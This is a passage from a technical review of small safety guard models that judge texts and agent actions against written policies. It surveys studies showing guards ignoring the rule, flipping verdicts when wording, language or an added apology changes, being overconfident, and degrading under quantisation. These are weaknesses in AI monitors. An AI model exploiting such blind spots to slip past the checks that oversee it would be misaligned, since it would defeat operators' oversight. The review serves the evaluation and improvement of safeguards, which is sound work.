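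The main test of LPG used a modified version of DynaBench. Half of the policies were shuffled, and the violated rules were removed from 30% of the unsafe examples, which were then relabeled "safe". LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, slightly above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. LPG took 0.87 seconds per example, compared with 7.0 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

The modified test is a poor measure of whether a model uses the rule, because it has more examples whose right answer is "safe" than the original. The ordinary Qwen3-4B scored 63.1% on it, up from 56.9% on the original, probably because it labels most examples safe anyway. DynaGuard-4B fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, a real sign of weakness, while LPG lost less than two points. But the paper gives no separate result for LPG on the examples with a missing rule, so it doesn't show how often LPG's verdict followed the policy.

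### Two rules and two cases

The audit of rule blindness by Sadhu and colleagues includes a stricter test. Each item has two rules and two cases, and the detector must judge each case under each rule. Here is a hypothetical item about how long a company may keep personal data:

- Rule A: delete customers' data within 90 days and employees' data within 365 days.
- Rule B: delete customers' data within 365 days and employees' data within 90 days.

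| Case | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept a customer's data for 200 days | Violation | Allowed |
| The company kept an employee's data for 200 days | Allowed | Violation |

The two rules contain the same words and numbers, and neither is stricter overall. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict across each row, and one that ignores the case gives the same verdict down each column, so either gets exactly two of the four right. To get all four right, a detector has to identify whose data the company kept, find the limit for that group and compare it with 200 days.

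A detector that guessed each verdict at random with equal odds would get all four right with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. But a detector that consistently ignores the rule never gets all four right, so it scores 0%. A score below 6.25% therefore suggests consistent verdicts that don't depend on the combination of rule and case.

The researchers built 200 items of this kind, 25 in each of eight areas such as health privacy and cybersecurity. In one item, the first rule sets a limit of $1,000 for dormant retail bank accounts and $5,000 for dormant institutional ones, and the second rule swaps the limits. Both cases involve an account holding $2,500. A program worked out the labels by comparing the numbers, so they don't depend on an annotator's judgment. The researchers also checked 45 items by hand and found mistakes in four, all cosmetic.

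Rules and cases need to be crossed because otherwise a probe can predict the verdict from the rule alone. An earlier version of the test paired each of 208 cases with one rule that permitted the conduct and one that prohibited it, so a permissive rule always meant "allowed" and a prohibitive one always meant "violation". A probe trained on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.887. On the crossed items, the same kind of probe scored 0.501.

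### Results on the crossed items

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.0% to 0.5% |
| LPG (4B) | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Best probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 7.0% |
| Best probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-word verdict | 0.507 | 0.0% |
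| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The scores of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are unsurprising because both are fixed-taxonomy guards and, as the researchers point out, never receive the rule. Their results show only that these guards are the wrong tool for the task. LPG's result is more informative because LPG did receive the rule, through the input meant for custom policies. It still got all four verdicts right on only two of the 200 items. LPG was the only guard tested that had been trained by its developers to read policies, so its result may not hold for others trained that way.

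The probes give some evidence that model size matters. The researchers trained the probes on the crossed items themselves, which gave the probes the best chance of detecting any trace of how the rule applies to the case. The researchers found no trace in the 1-billion-parameter model and a weak one in the two 8-billion-parameter models. The 7.0% for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance, but the 11.0% for Qwen3-8B probably isn't. Since the comparison covers only three models from two families, it can't show how quickly the ability grows with size.

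The last two rows show results for the same model on the same rules and cases. Llama-3.1-8B got no items entirely right when it had to answer in one word, but about three-quarters of the items entirely right when it could reason first. The model clearly had the knowledge to apply the rules, but could not use it in a single step. Its success also shows that the items are solvable. LPG's ten latent steps did not have the same effect as written reasoning, perhaps because LPG had not practised on rules of this kind.

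The reasoning result comes from only 40 items, one prompt and one random seed. A score of 74.4% corresponds to 29 out of 39 items, so one item seems to have been left out. The researchers estimate that the true rate is between 59% and 85%, and even 59% is far above the one-word score. They did not give the one-word version the same amount of computation, so they do not conclude that reasoning is necessary.

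Another limitation is that every item requires comparing numbers. A guard could find the right limit in the rule but get the comparison wrong, which is plausible given DynaGuard-8B's trouble with counting. Guards may follow changes more reliably in rules without numerical limits, such as those against harassment or medical advice.

### LPG under the opposite rule

Sadhu and colleagues also ran the removal, reordering and replacement tests on LPG itself. They used 200 violations from the crossed items and put each violated rule in a list with four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the 200. The researchers then changed the list and counted how many of those 182 verdicts changed to "safe":

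| Change to the policy | Verdicts that changed to "safe" | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all the rules | 44.5% | Change |
| Removing only the violated rule | 44.5% | Change |
| Replacing the violated rule with its permissive counterpart | 7.1% | Change |
| Adding more irrelevant rules | 2.7% | No change |

LPG still flagged more than half of the cases when it had no rules, and it flagged 93% when it had a rule that expressly allowed the conduct. This suggests that LPG's verdict depends mostly on whether a rule covers the same subject as the case, and little on what the rule permits. That would explain why removing the rules has a much larger effect than replacing them, and it means that removal tests can overestimate how much a guard's verdict depends on the content of its rules. The figures for Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-8B might also be lower if researchers replaced the rules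 instead of removing them.

LPG did well on the other checks. Its verdict stayed the same in 92.5% of cases when the researchers reordered the rules, and it gave the correct number of the violated rule 91% to 95% of the time. These results don't prove that LPG applies the policy, because it can find the relevant rule without working out whether the case breaks it. A human reviewer who sees "unsafe, policy 3" would still have to check what policy 3 says.

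In the audit, LPG showed a similar result on DynaBench, where the rules aren't all numeric. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated conversation, and 0.913 with no policy. LPG probably scored higher without a policy because it can read only 1,024 tokens in this setup, and a long policy pushes out part of the conversation. That would explain why any policy lowered the score, but not why the correct policy was no better than a wrong one. Perhaps LPG couldn't see enough of the conversation to benefit from the right rules.

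### Repairing accuracy without reading the rule

An operator can greatly improve a guard's accuracy without making its verdicts depend on the rule. For instance, resetting Qwen3Guard-8B's threshold raised its F1 on the audit's regulatory cases from 0.158 to 0.804. The audit's main comparison gives 0.804 as the score with ten labelled pairs, but its more detailed results give 0.766 for ten pairs and 0.804 for all the available calibration data. Both scores are clearly better than the 0.667 that flagging everything would have scored, since half of the cases were violations.

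Qwen3Guard never receives the rule, so the improvement cannot come from using it. The violations tended to look worse than the other cases. On the crossed items, where they did not look worse, the guard's AUROC was only 0.515, and changing the threshold would not help.

This matters when an operator changes a policy. If the operator sets the threshold using cases labelled under the old policy, the guard may appear to apply that policy well. After the change, it will still give the same scores to the same texts. Resetting the threshold with new labels can make the guard stricter or more lenient overall, but it can't make the guard swap its verdicts on two cases, as the change from rule A to rule B requires.

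The researchers found the same weakness in a detector of their own, which sorts cases by the internal activations of a 1-billion-parameter language model. They refitted it on regulatory cases under several conditions:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case and correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case and a rule from a different field | 0.955 |
| Case alone | 0.955 |
| Rule alone | 0.563 |

Because the researchers refitted the detector each time, the table shows that these cases can be sorted almost perfectly without the rule. It doesn't show that every detector would ignore a rule it needed, so the crossed items are better evidence of whether the verdict depends on the rule.

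### Guards trained on changing rules

Guards whose training examples pair the same text with conflicting rules should be less prone to rule blindness. CoPE and Shieldstral were both trained this way, but neither developer's published test measures whether the verdict changes when only the rule changes.

CoPE's training came closest to the removal test because it included policies with individual groups or definitions deleted. But the precision, recall and F1 that Chakrabarti and colleagues report do not measure how often CoPE changed its verdict on a text when the policy changed. A guard can also score fairly well on their tests without adapting much to the policy. ShieldGemma, which has a fixed taxonomy, had an F1 of 80% on their hate-speech test and 85% on sexual content, compared with CoPE's 91% and 89%.

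The final test in *Shieldstral* changes the text but keeps the question the same. It would be easy to add a test that keeps the text and changes the question. For the text about kidnapping, asking about kidnapping instead of physical harm should change the answer from "no" to "yes". Counting how often Shieldstral gets both answers right would show directly whether its answers depend on the question.

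SingGuard's developers tested their guard under changed rules and found that training had not made it any better at accepting texts that the changes newly allowed.

The guards in *AdaGuard* were trained more directly. (They come from China's National University of Defense Technology and are unrelated to Capital One's guard of the same name.) The researchers took records of AI agents at work and changed a permission, condition, numerical limit or exception in the policy, so that the same action could become a violation or stop being one. They also kept the policy fixed and changed a detail of the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation. They had 10,939 training examples in all.

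The table gives accuracy on the project's own test and on DynaBench. About half of the examples in each are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Guard | Project's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did much better on their own project's test, so part of what they learned seems specific to the policies and texts they trained on. The clearest example is the smallest AdaGuard, which beat GPT-5.2 on its own project's test but did no better than guessing on DynaBench. The larger versions' performance dropped less. A small model may therefore learn to follow one style of policy but not policies in general.

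These scores count each example separately, so a guard that got one of two conflicting verdicts right would get half the credit, even though it might have ignored the policy. The 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard named exactly the right set of violated rules in only 77.1% of examples. LPG's results show that even a correct citation does not prove the verdict depends on the rule.

### The same image under different policies

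*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark that does count paired verdicts. It has 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations, and nearly every image is acceptable under some of its policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy may allow nudity that a family policy forbids. These rules depend on context instead of numerical limits, so the benchmark avoids one weakness of the crossed items.

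Its policy-shift score gives a model credit only when it handles a change of policy correctly for the same image. The table compares this with ordinary F1:

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 47.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 3B | 66.7 | 64.8 |
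| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Of the four Qwen models, the smallest had the highest F1 and the lowest policy-shift score. Its accuracy was only 51%, so its high F1 probably came from flagging most images under any policy. The policy-shift score rose steadily with model size, but even the 72-billion-parameter model scored far below the specially trained 3-billion-parameter guard.

Song and colleagues built both guards from the Qwen models of the same size. They first trained them to follow policies whose order and labels varied at random. They then showed them the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that permits it, and added this penalty:

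max(0, m − [s(blocking) − s(permitting)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both policies and receives the full penalty m, however well it recognises harmful images. The comparison with the original Qwen models suggests that this kind of training can improve a small model much more than making it larger.

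Size still mattered for unfamiliar policies. On the kinds of policy used in training, the smaller guard had the higher policy-shift score, 79.0 against 73.8. On policies kept out of training, it fell to 50.5, while the larger guard scored 70.4.

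## Whether verdicts stay the same when only the wording or presentation changes

Two people who write the same rule will rarely choose the same words. If a classifier's verdicts depend on the rule's wording, an operator who sees more flagged texts this week can't tell whether users are behaving differently or someone edited the prompt. Verdicts should also stay the same when a chatbot's answer gains a polite opening or a user makes the same request in another language.

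### Counting the flips

Counting the verdicts that flip after a change of wording isn't enough, because some would have flipped anyway. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, a model on a shared server can answer the same prompt differently, because the server groups requests differently each time and this slightly alters the arithmetic. The useful figure is therefore a difference:

excess flips = flips after rewording − flips between identical runs

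Subtracting the flip rate between identical runs can greatly change the result. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped when a policy was reworded. Without the subtraction, it would have looked like the least stable of their four main models. But 6.8% of its verdicts also flipped between identical runs, so the rewording accounted for only about 1 percentage point.

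### Rewording the policy

Like a policy-conditioned guard, the models in this test read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labelled the record safe or unsafe. However, they were general models run through commercial services, and none was a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. The table gives the excess flips in percentage points, and its last column covers a second policy with a different structure.

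| Model | Flips between identical runs | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three | All three, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Not tested |

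Moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for three of the four smaller commercial models, which matters because exceptions often decide hard cases. Before the experiment, the researchers set 5 points as the threshold for practical importance, and only Gemini's average under the first policy exceeded it. Gemini also returned many answers that the researchers' program could not read. Counting those as flips would raise its average from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

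Under the first policy, Gemini was the most sensitive of the four models and GPT-5.4-mini the least, but GPT-5.4-mini became the most sensitive under the second. The policy may not explain the whole change, because the test of the second policy used cases from only one of the two original datasets, and GPT-5.4-mini's excess on that dataset was already 3.2 points under the first policy. Gemini's excess fell from 7.6 to 3.2 points when the researchers later repeated the test with the first policy, perhaps because Google had updated the model. An operator would therefore need to test its own policy and repeat the test after each model update.

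The researchers also checked whether the policy affected the models' verdicts at all, by replacing a strict version with a lenient one. This flipped 32% of Claude's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516 flips, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe". The verdicts clearly depended on how strict the policy was, but a model that became more lenient about everything would produce the same pattern, so the direction of the flips can't show whether the right verdicts changed.

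Some instability is excusable when a case is ambiguous, but Weng and colleagues report that 18% to 43% of each model's flips after meaning-preserving rewrites were on clear cases. These shares include flips that would have happened anyway. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31%, even though rewording caused no flips beyond those expected anyway. The excess on clear cases alone is better evidence, and it ranged from 2.7 to 6.5 points across the four smaller commercial models.

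### Model size and the layout of the prompt

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* covers smaller models but not safety checks. In its main comparison, ten instruction-trained models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters classified film reviews as positive or negative, sorted news by topic, decided whether one sentence follows from another, and answered two sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

Classifying the film reviews is the closest task to a simple toxicity check, since both involve judging the tone of a short text. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a little like deciding whether a case falls under a rule. None of the tasks has a written policy with definitions and exceptions, so the results show how sensitive small models are to prompts in general but don't measure how well they would apply a reworded safety rule.

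The table gives the gap between best and worst accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models. The four prompts differed in wording, order, worked examples and how explicitly they stated the task.

| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2 | 41.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.8 | 61.0 | 40.2 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 8.4 | 37.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 37.4 | 25.4 |
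| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 23.6 | 21.8 |

Parameter count did not predict stability. Across the five tasks, correlations between size and the gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, an operator can't assume that a 7-billion-parameter model will be more stable than one with 3 billion. Stability on one task also didn't guarantee stability on another, as the smaller Qwen model shows.

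The position of the instruction greatly affected accuracy. The researchers compared prompts that kept the instruction next to the question with one that put the instruction and labels before the text and asked for the answer after it. On film reviews and news, the second layout lowered accuracy for all five models compared, by 6 to 47 points. Gemma 3 4B fell from 92% to 49% on film reviews, about as accurate as guessing. A safety prompt that gives the rule before the text could have the same problem, although training a guard model on that layout might prevent it.

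Sometimes the program that reads the answers is at fault. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on one exam, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Their program looked for the answer's letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models often put it in the middle of a sentence. Changing how the program found the answer restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A guard that writes out its reasoning could appear unstable for the same reason.

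### Rewording the text

Experiments that change the text being judged include small guards. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and checked whether any paraphrase flipped a guard's verdict. They then trained each guard to give all versions of a response similar scores. The table gives flip rates, averaged over responses that the guard had rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe or in between, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate safety benchmark.

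| Guard | Flip rate, before → after training | Accuracy, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

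Before training, the larger guard in each family was slightly more stable, but the training made far more difference than size.

The flip rates look high partly because a response counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, ten paraphrases would give a flip rate of about 40%. The average also weights the three groups of responses equally, although for every guard, under 1% of the responses rated confidently safe flipped.

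Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, even though the researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model to filter out bad ones. On a standard test, people had rated only 64% of the sentence pairs the model accepted as very similar. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%. In one example from the paper, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", which many readers would find more hostile.

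Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, kept more of the input fixed. They tested 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, and changed only the user's original request. The agent's actions, the correct labels and the guards' instructions stayed the same. They also made trivial changes to the request's spacing, and subtracted the rate of verdict flips this caused from the rate caused by rewording or translation. The excess flip rates below are in percentage points.

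| Guard | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions flagged | Excess flips, English rewording | Excess flips, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 12.8% | 3.9% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 98.9% | 37.1% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 77.3% | 29.8% | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | 26.2% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 35.0% | −0.1 | 0.1 |

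Rewording the English had little effect on the general models. Translation had a larger effect, especially into languages with less available text. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters in the main analysis, the average excess rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. All the significant losses of recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to flag more safe actions instead.

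Low averages can hide large changes for particular users. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's actions on one request for a Paris hotel, but 92% after the researchers translated the request into Turkish. Subtracting the effect of spacing also hides a weakness, since spacing changes alone flipped 4.5% of TS-Guard's verdicts.

### Apologies and other superficial features

Safe chatbot answers often begin with an apology, so a model may learn to treat apologies as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 general-purpose models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. Each model chose the safer of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. Trained annotators had labelled 2,303 pairs of answers covering child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

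In one test, the researchers paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology but was otherwise identical. The right verdict was a tie, since an apology doesn't make harmful content safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time. Llama 3 8B chose it 48 percentage points more often than the original, and Llama 3 70B chose it 66 points more often.

A second test used answers from two different chatbots and measured how much an apology changed the share of comparisons that a chatbot won. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers. Positive numbers mean a preference for the apology or for the answer shown first.

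| Smaller / larger model | Agreement with people | Shift from apology (points) | Shift from order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B / 70B | 66% / 71% | 12 / 6 | 4 / 18 |
| Command R / R Plus | 62% / 62% | −8 / 1 | 0 / 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B / Mistral Large | 65% / 68% | 5 / 1 | −1 / −12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku / Sonnet | 66% / 70% | 10 / 4 | −29 / −16 |
| GPT-4o mini / GPT-4o | 69% / 68% | 12 / 13 | −23 / −15 |

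The larger models usually agreed with people more often and were less affected by apologies, but in three of the five families the smaller model was less affected by the order of the answers. Agreement with people was therefore a poor predictor of stability. A classifier that judges one text at a time avoids the order problem, but an apology in the text could still mislead it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether an answer contains a specific harm instead of which answer is safer. Their suggested question is closer to how a prompt-based classifier works.

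They also tried juries, in which several models vote. A jury of the five smaller models agreed with people 70% of the time, more than any of its members did. The most stable jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because some of their biases were opposite. Voting can cancel opposite biases, but most of the models favoured apologies, and this jury still did too. It was also still affected by order. The researchers chose its members using results from the same tests, so it might do less well on new data.

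A user's message can similarly mislead a guard that is supposed to judge only the chatbot's answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* replaced the answers with a blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe message, but 16% after an unsafe one.

### Stable verdicts that are wrong

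A model that always answers "safe" is perfectly stable, and one that flags few texts will also look fairly stable. If a model flags the same share s of texts before and after a change, at most 2s of its verdicts can flip. Gemma 4 E2B flagged only 6.5% of the actions in the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, so if it flagged the same share after rewording, at most 13% of its verdicts could have flipped. Its low flip rate is weak evidence of good judgment, since it caught only 12.8% of the unsafe actions.

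Training a guard to give the same verdict on every paraphrase can make it less accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guards towards the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts flipped less often, but accuracy fell because the guards increasingly rated everything safe. Their final method avoided this by choosing a more cautious target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. Even after training with that method, ShieldGemma 2B was right on only 49% of BeaverTails, although its flip rate was 6.5%.

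A change in verdict can also correct a mistake. In one case from Weng and colleagues, an agent rightly refused an illegal request, but the model labelled the record unsafe in every repeated run. Moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy changed the verdict to the correct one, "safe".

Gemini 3.8 Flash was accurate and stable in the study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, but it gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request. The agent's actions evidently contained enough information to judge these cases, so the test can't show whether Gemini would use the request when the verdict depended on it.

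### Whether a guard's confidence is reliable

If a guard's confidence were reliable, an operator could send its low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found nine guards to be generally overconfident. Average calibration error ranged from 14% to 29% on users' prompts and from 11% to 28% on chatbots' responses. Even a guard that classified well could be poorly calibrated, as with the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%.

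*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer tests, where Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but their confidence was less reliable. The researchers also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. These are especially harmful because an operator who reviews only low-confidence verdicts would never see them.

Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. Since scaling can't move a score across 0.5, the drop must come from responses moving between confidence groups.

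Contextual calibration can change verdicts, and it needs no labelled examples. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gave a real prompt an 80% probability of being safe, the corrected probability of "unsafe" would be:

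(0.20 / 0.095) / (0.20 / 0.095 + 0.80 / 0.905) ≈ 0.70

The verdict would change from "safe" to "unsafe". This method lowered Llama Guard 3's average calibration error on prompts from 16.1% to 15.4%, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. An operator would need labelled examples to find out whether it had helped.

A small model's stated confidence can overstate its accuracy more than its probabilities do. On the harder exam in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five models with 3 to 7.6 billion parameters were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their probabilities. The exam had ten options per question, so it was much harder than a yes-or-no safety check. On the easier tasks, neither kind of confidence was consistently better.

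Ovalle and colleagues noticed that reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, and this clustering can be extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient? (2026)* compares guards that judge images and text. A guard trained only on labels had a calibration error of 4.3%, while 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1.

### Compressing the weights

Operators often compress a small classifier further to fit it on a phone or cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This slightly changes the values z_yes and z_no that determine the verdict.

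A result proved in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) implies that if compression changes z_yes and z_no by less than δ each, a verdict at a threshold of 0.5 can flip only when the two were originally less than 2δ apart. With δ = 0.5, only verdicts on texts that originally scored between about 0.27 and 0.73 could flip, so borderline texts are the most at risk. This fits an experiment by Proskurina and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). They found that 4-bit compression increased calibration error and had the most effect where the original model was already uncertain.

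Compression usually lowers accuracy only a little. Three general models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) lost 2.8 to 3.7 points on science questions when compressed to 4 bits. The researchers recommend calibrating the compressed model, because a threshold chosen for the original may not suit the compressed model's scores. Ordinary quality tests can also miss a loss of safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes compressed chat models that kept acceptable scores on these tests but became worse at refusing harmful requests.

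There is little direct evidence on how compression affects guard models. In a 100-case security test, *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications (2026)* found that Llama Guard 3 8B detected 33% of the attacks and its 8-bit version detected 28%. This five-case difference could be due to chance. The compressed version used half the memory but took more than twice as long per case, so compression doesn't always make a guard faster. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested a compressed Qwen classifier that lost 3.6 points of F1 on standard prompts.

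*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard for phones that its developers found safer and more efficient than its predecessors. But they removed parts of the network as well as lowering its precision, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lower precision. None of these results for guards include the share of individual verdicts that compression flipped, and average accuracy can hide such changes.

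### Small guards under a reworded policy

None of these studies tests a policy-conditioned guard of under 10 billion parameters on policy rewrites that people have checked for equivalent meaning and also corrects for variation between repeated runs. The tests of small guards changed the text or the user's request, while Weng and colleagues changed the policy but used commercial models. LPG's developers reordered its rules, which is a narrower test than rewriting them. Shieldstral's training included paraphrased questions, which should help, but its published scores don't show how many verdicts change with the phrasing.

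It is also unknown whether moving an exception affects small guards as much as it affected DeepSeek, or whether they would apply a translated policy as they apply the original. An operator could test its own guard with fairly little effort, because counting how often verdicts flip requires no labelled texts. With 500 texts and a flip rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. The test should also include some changes that ought to alter the verdict.
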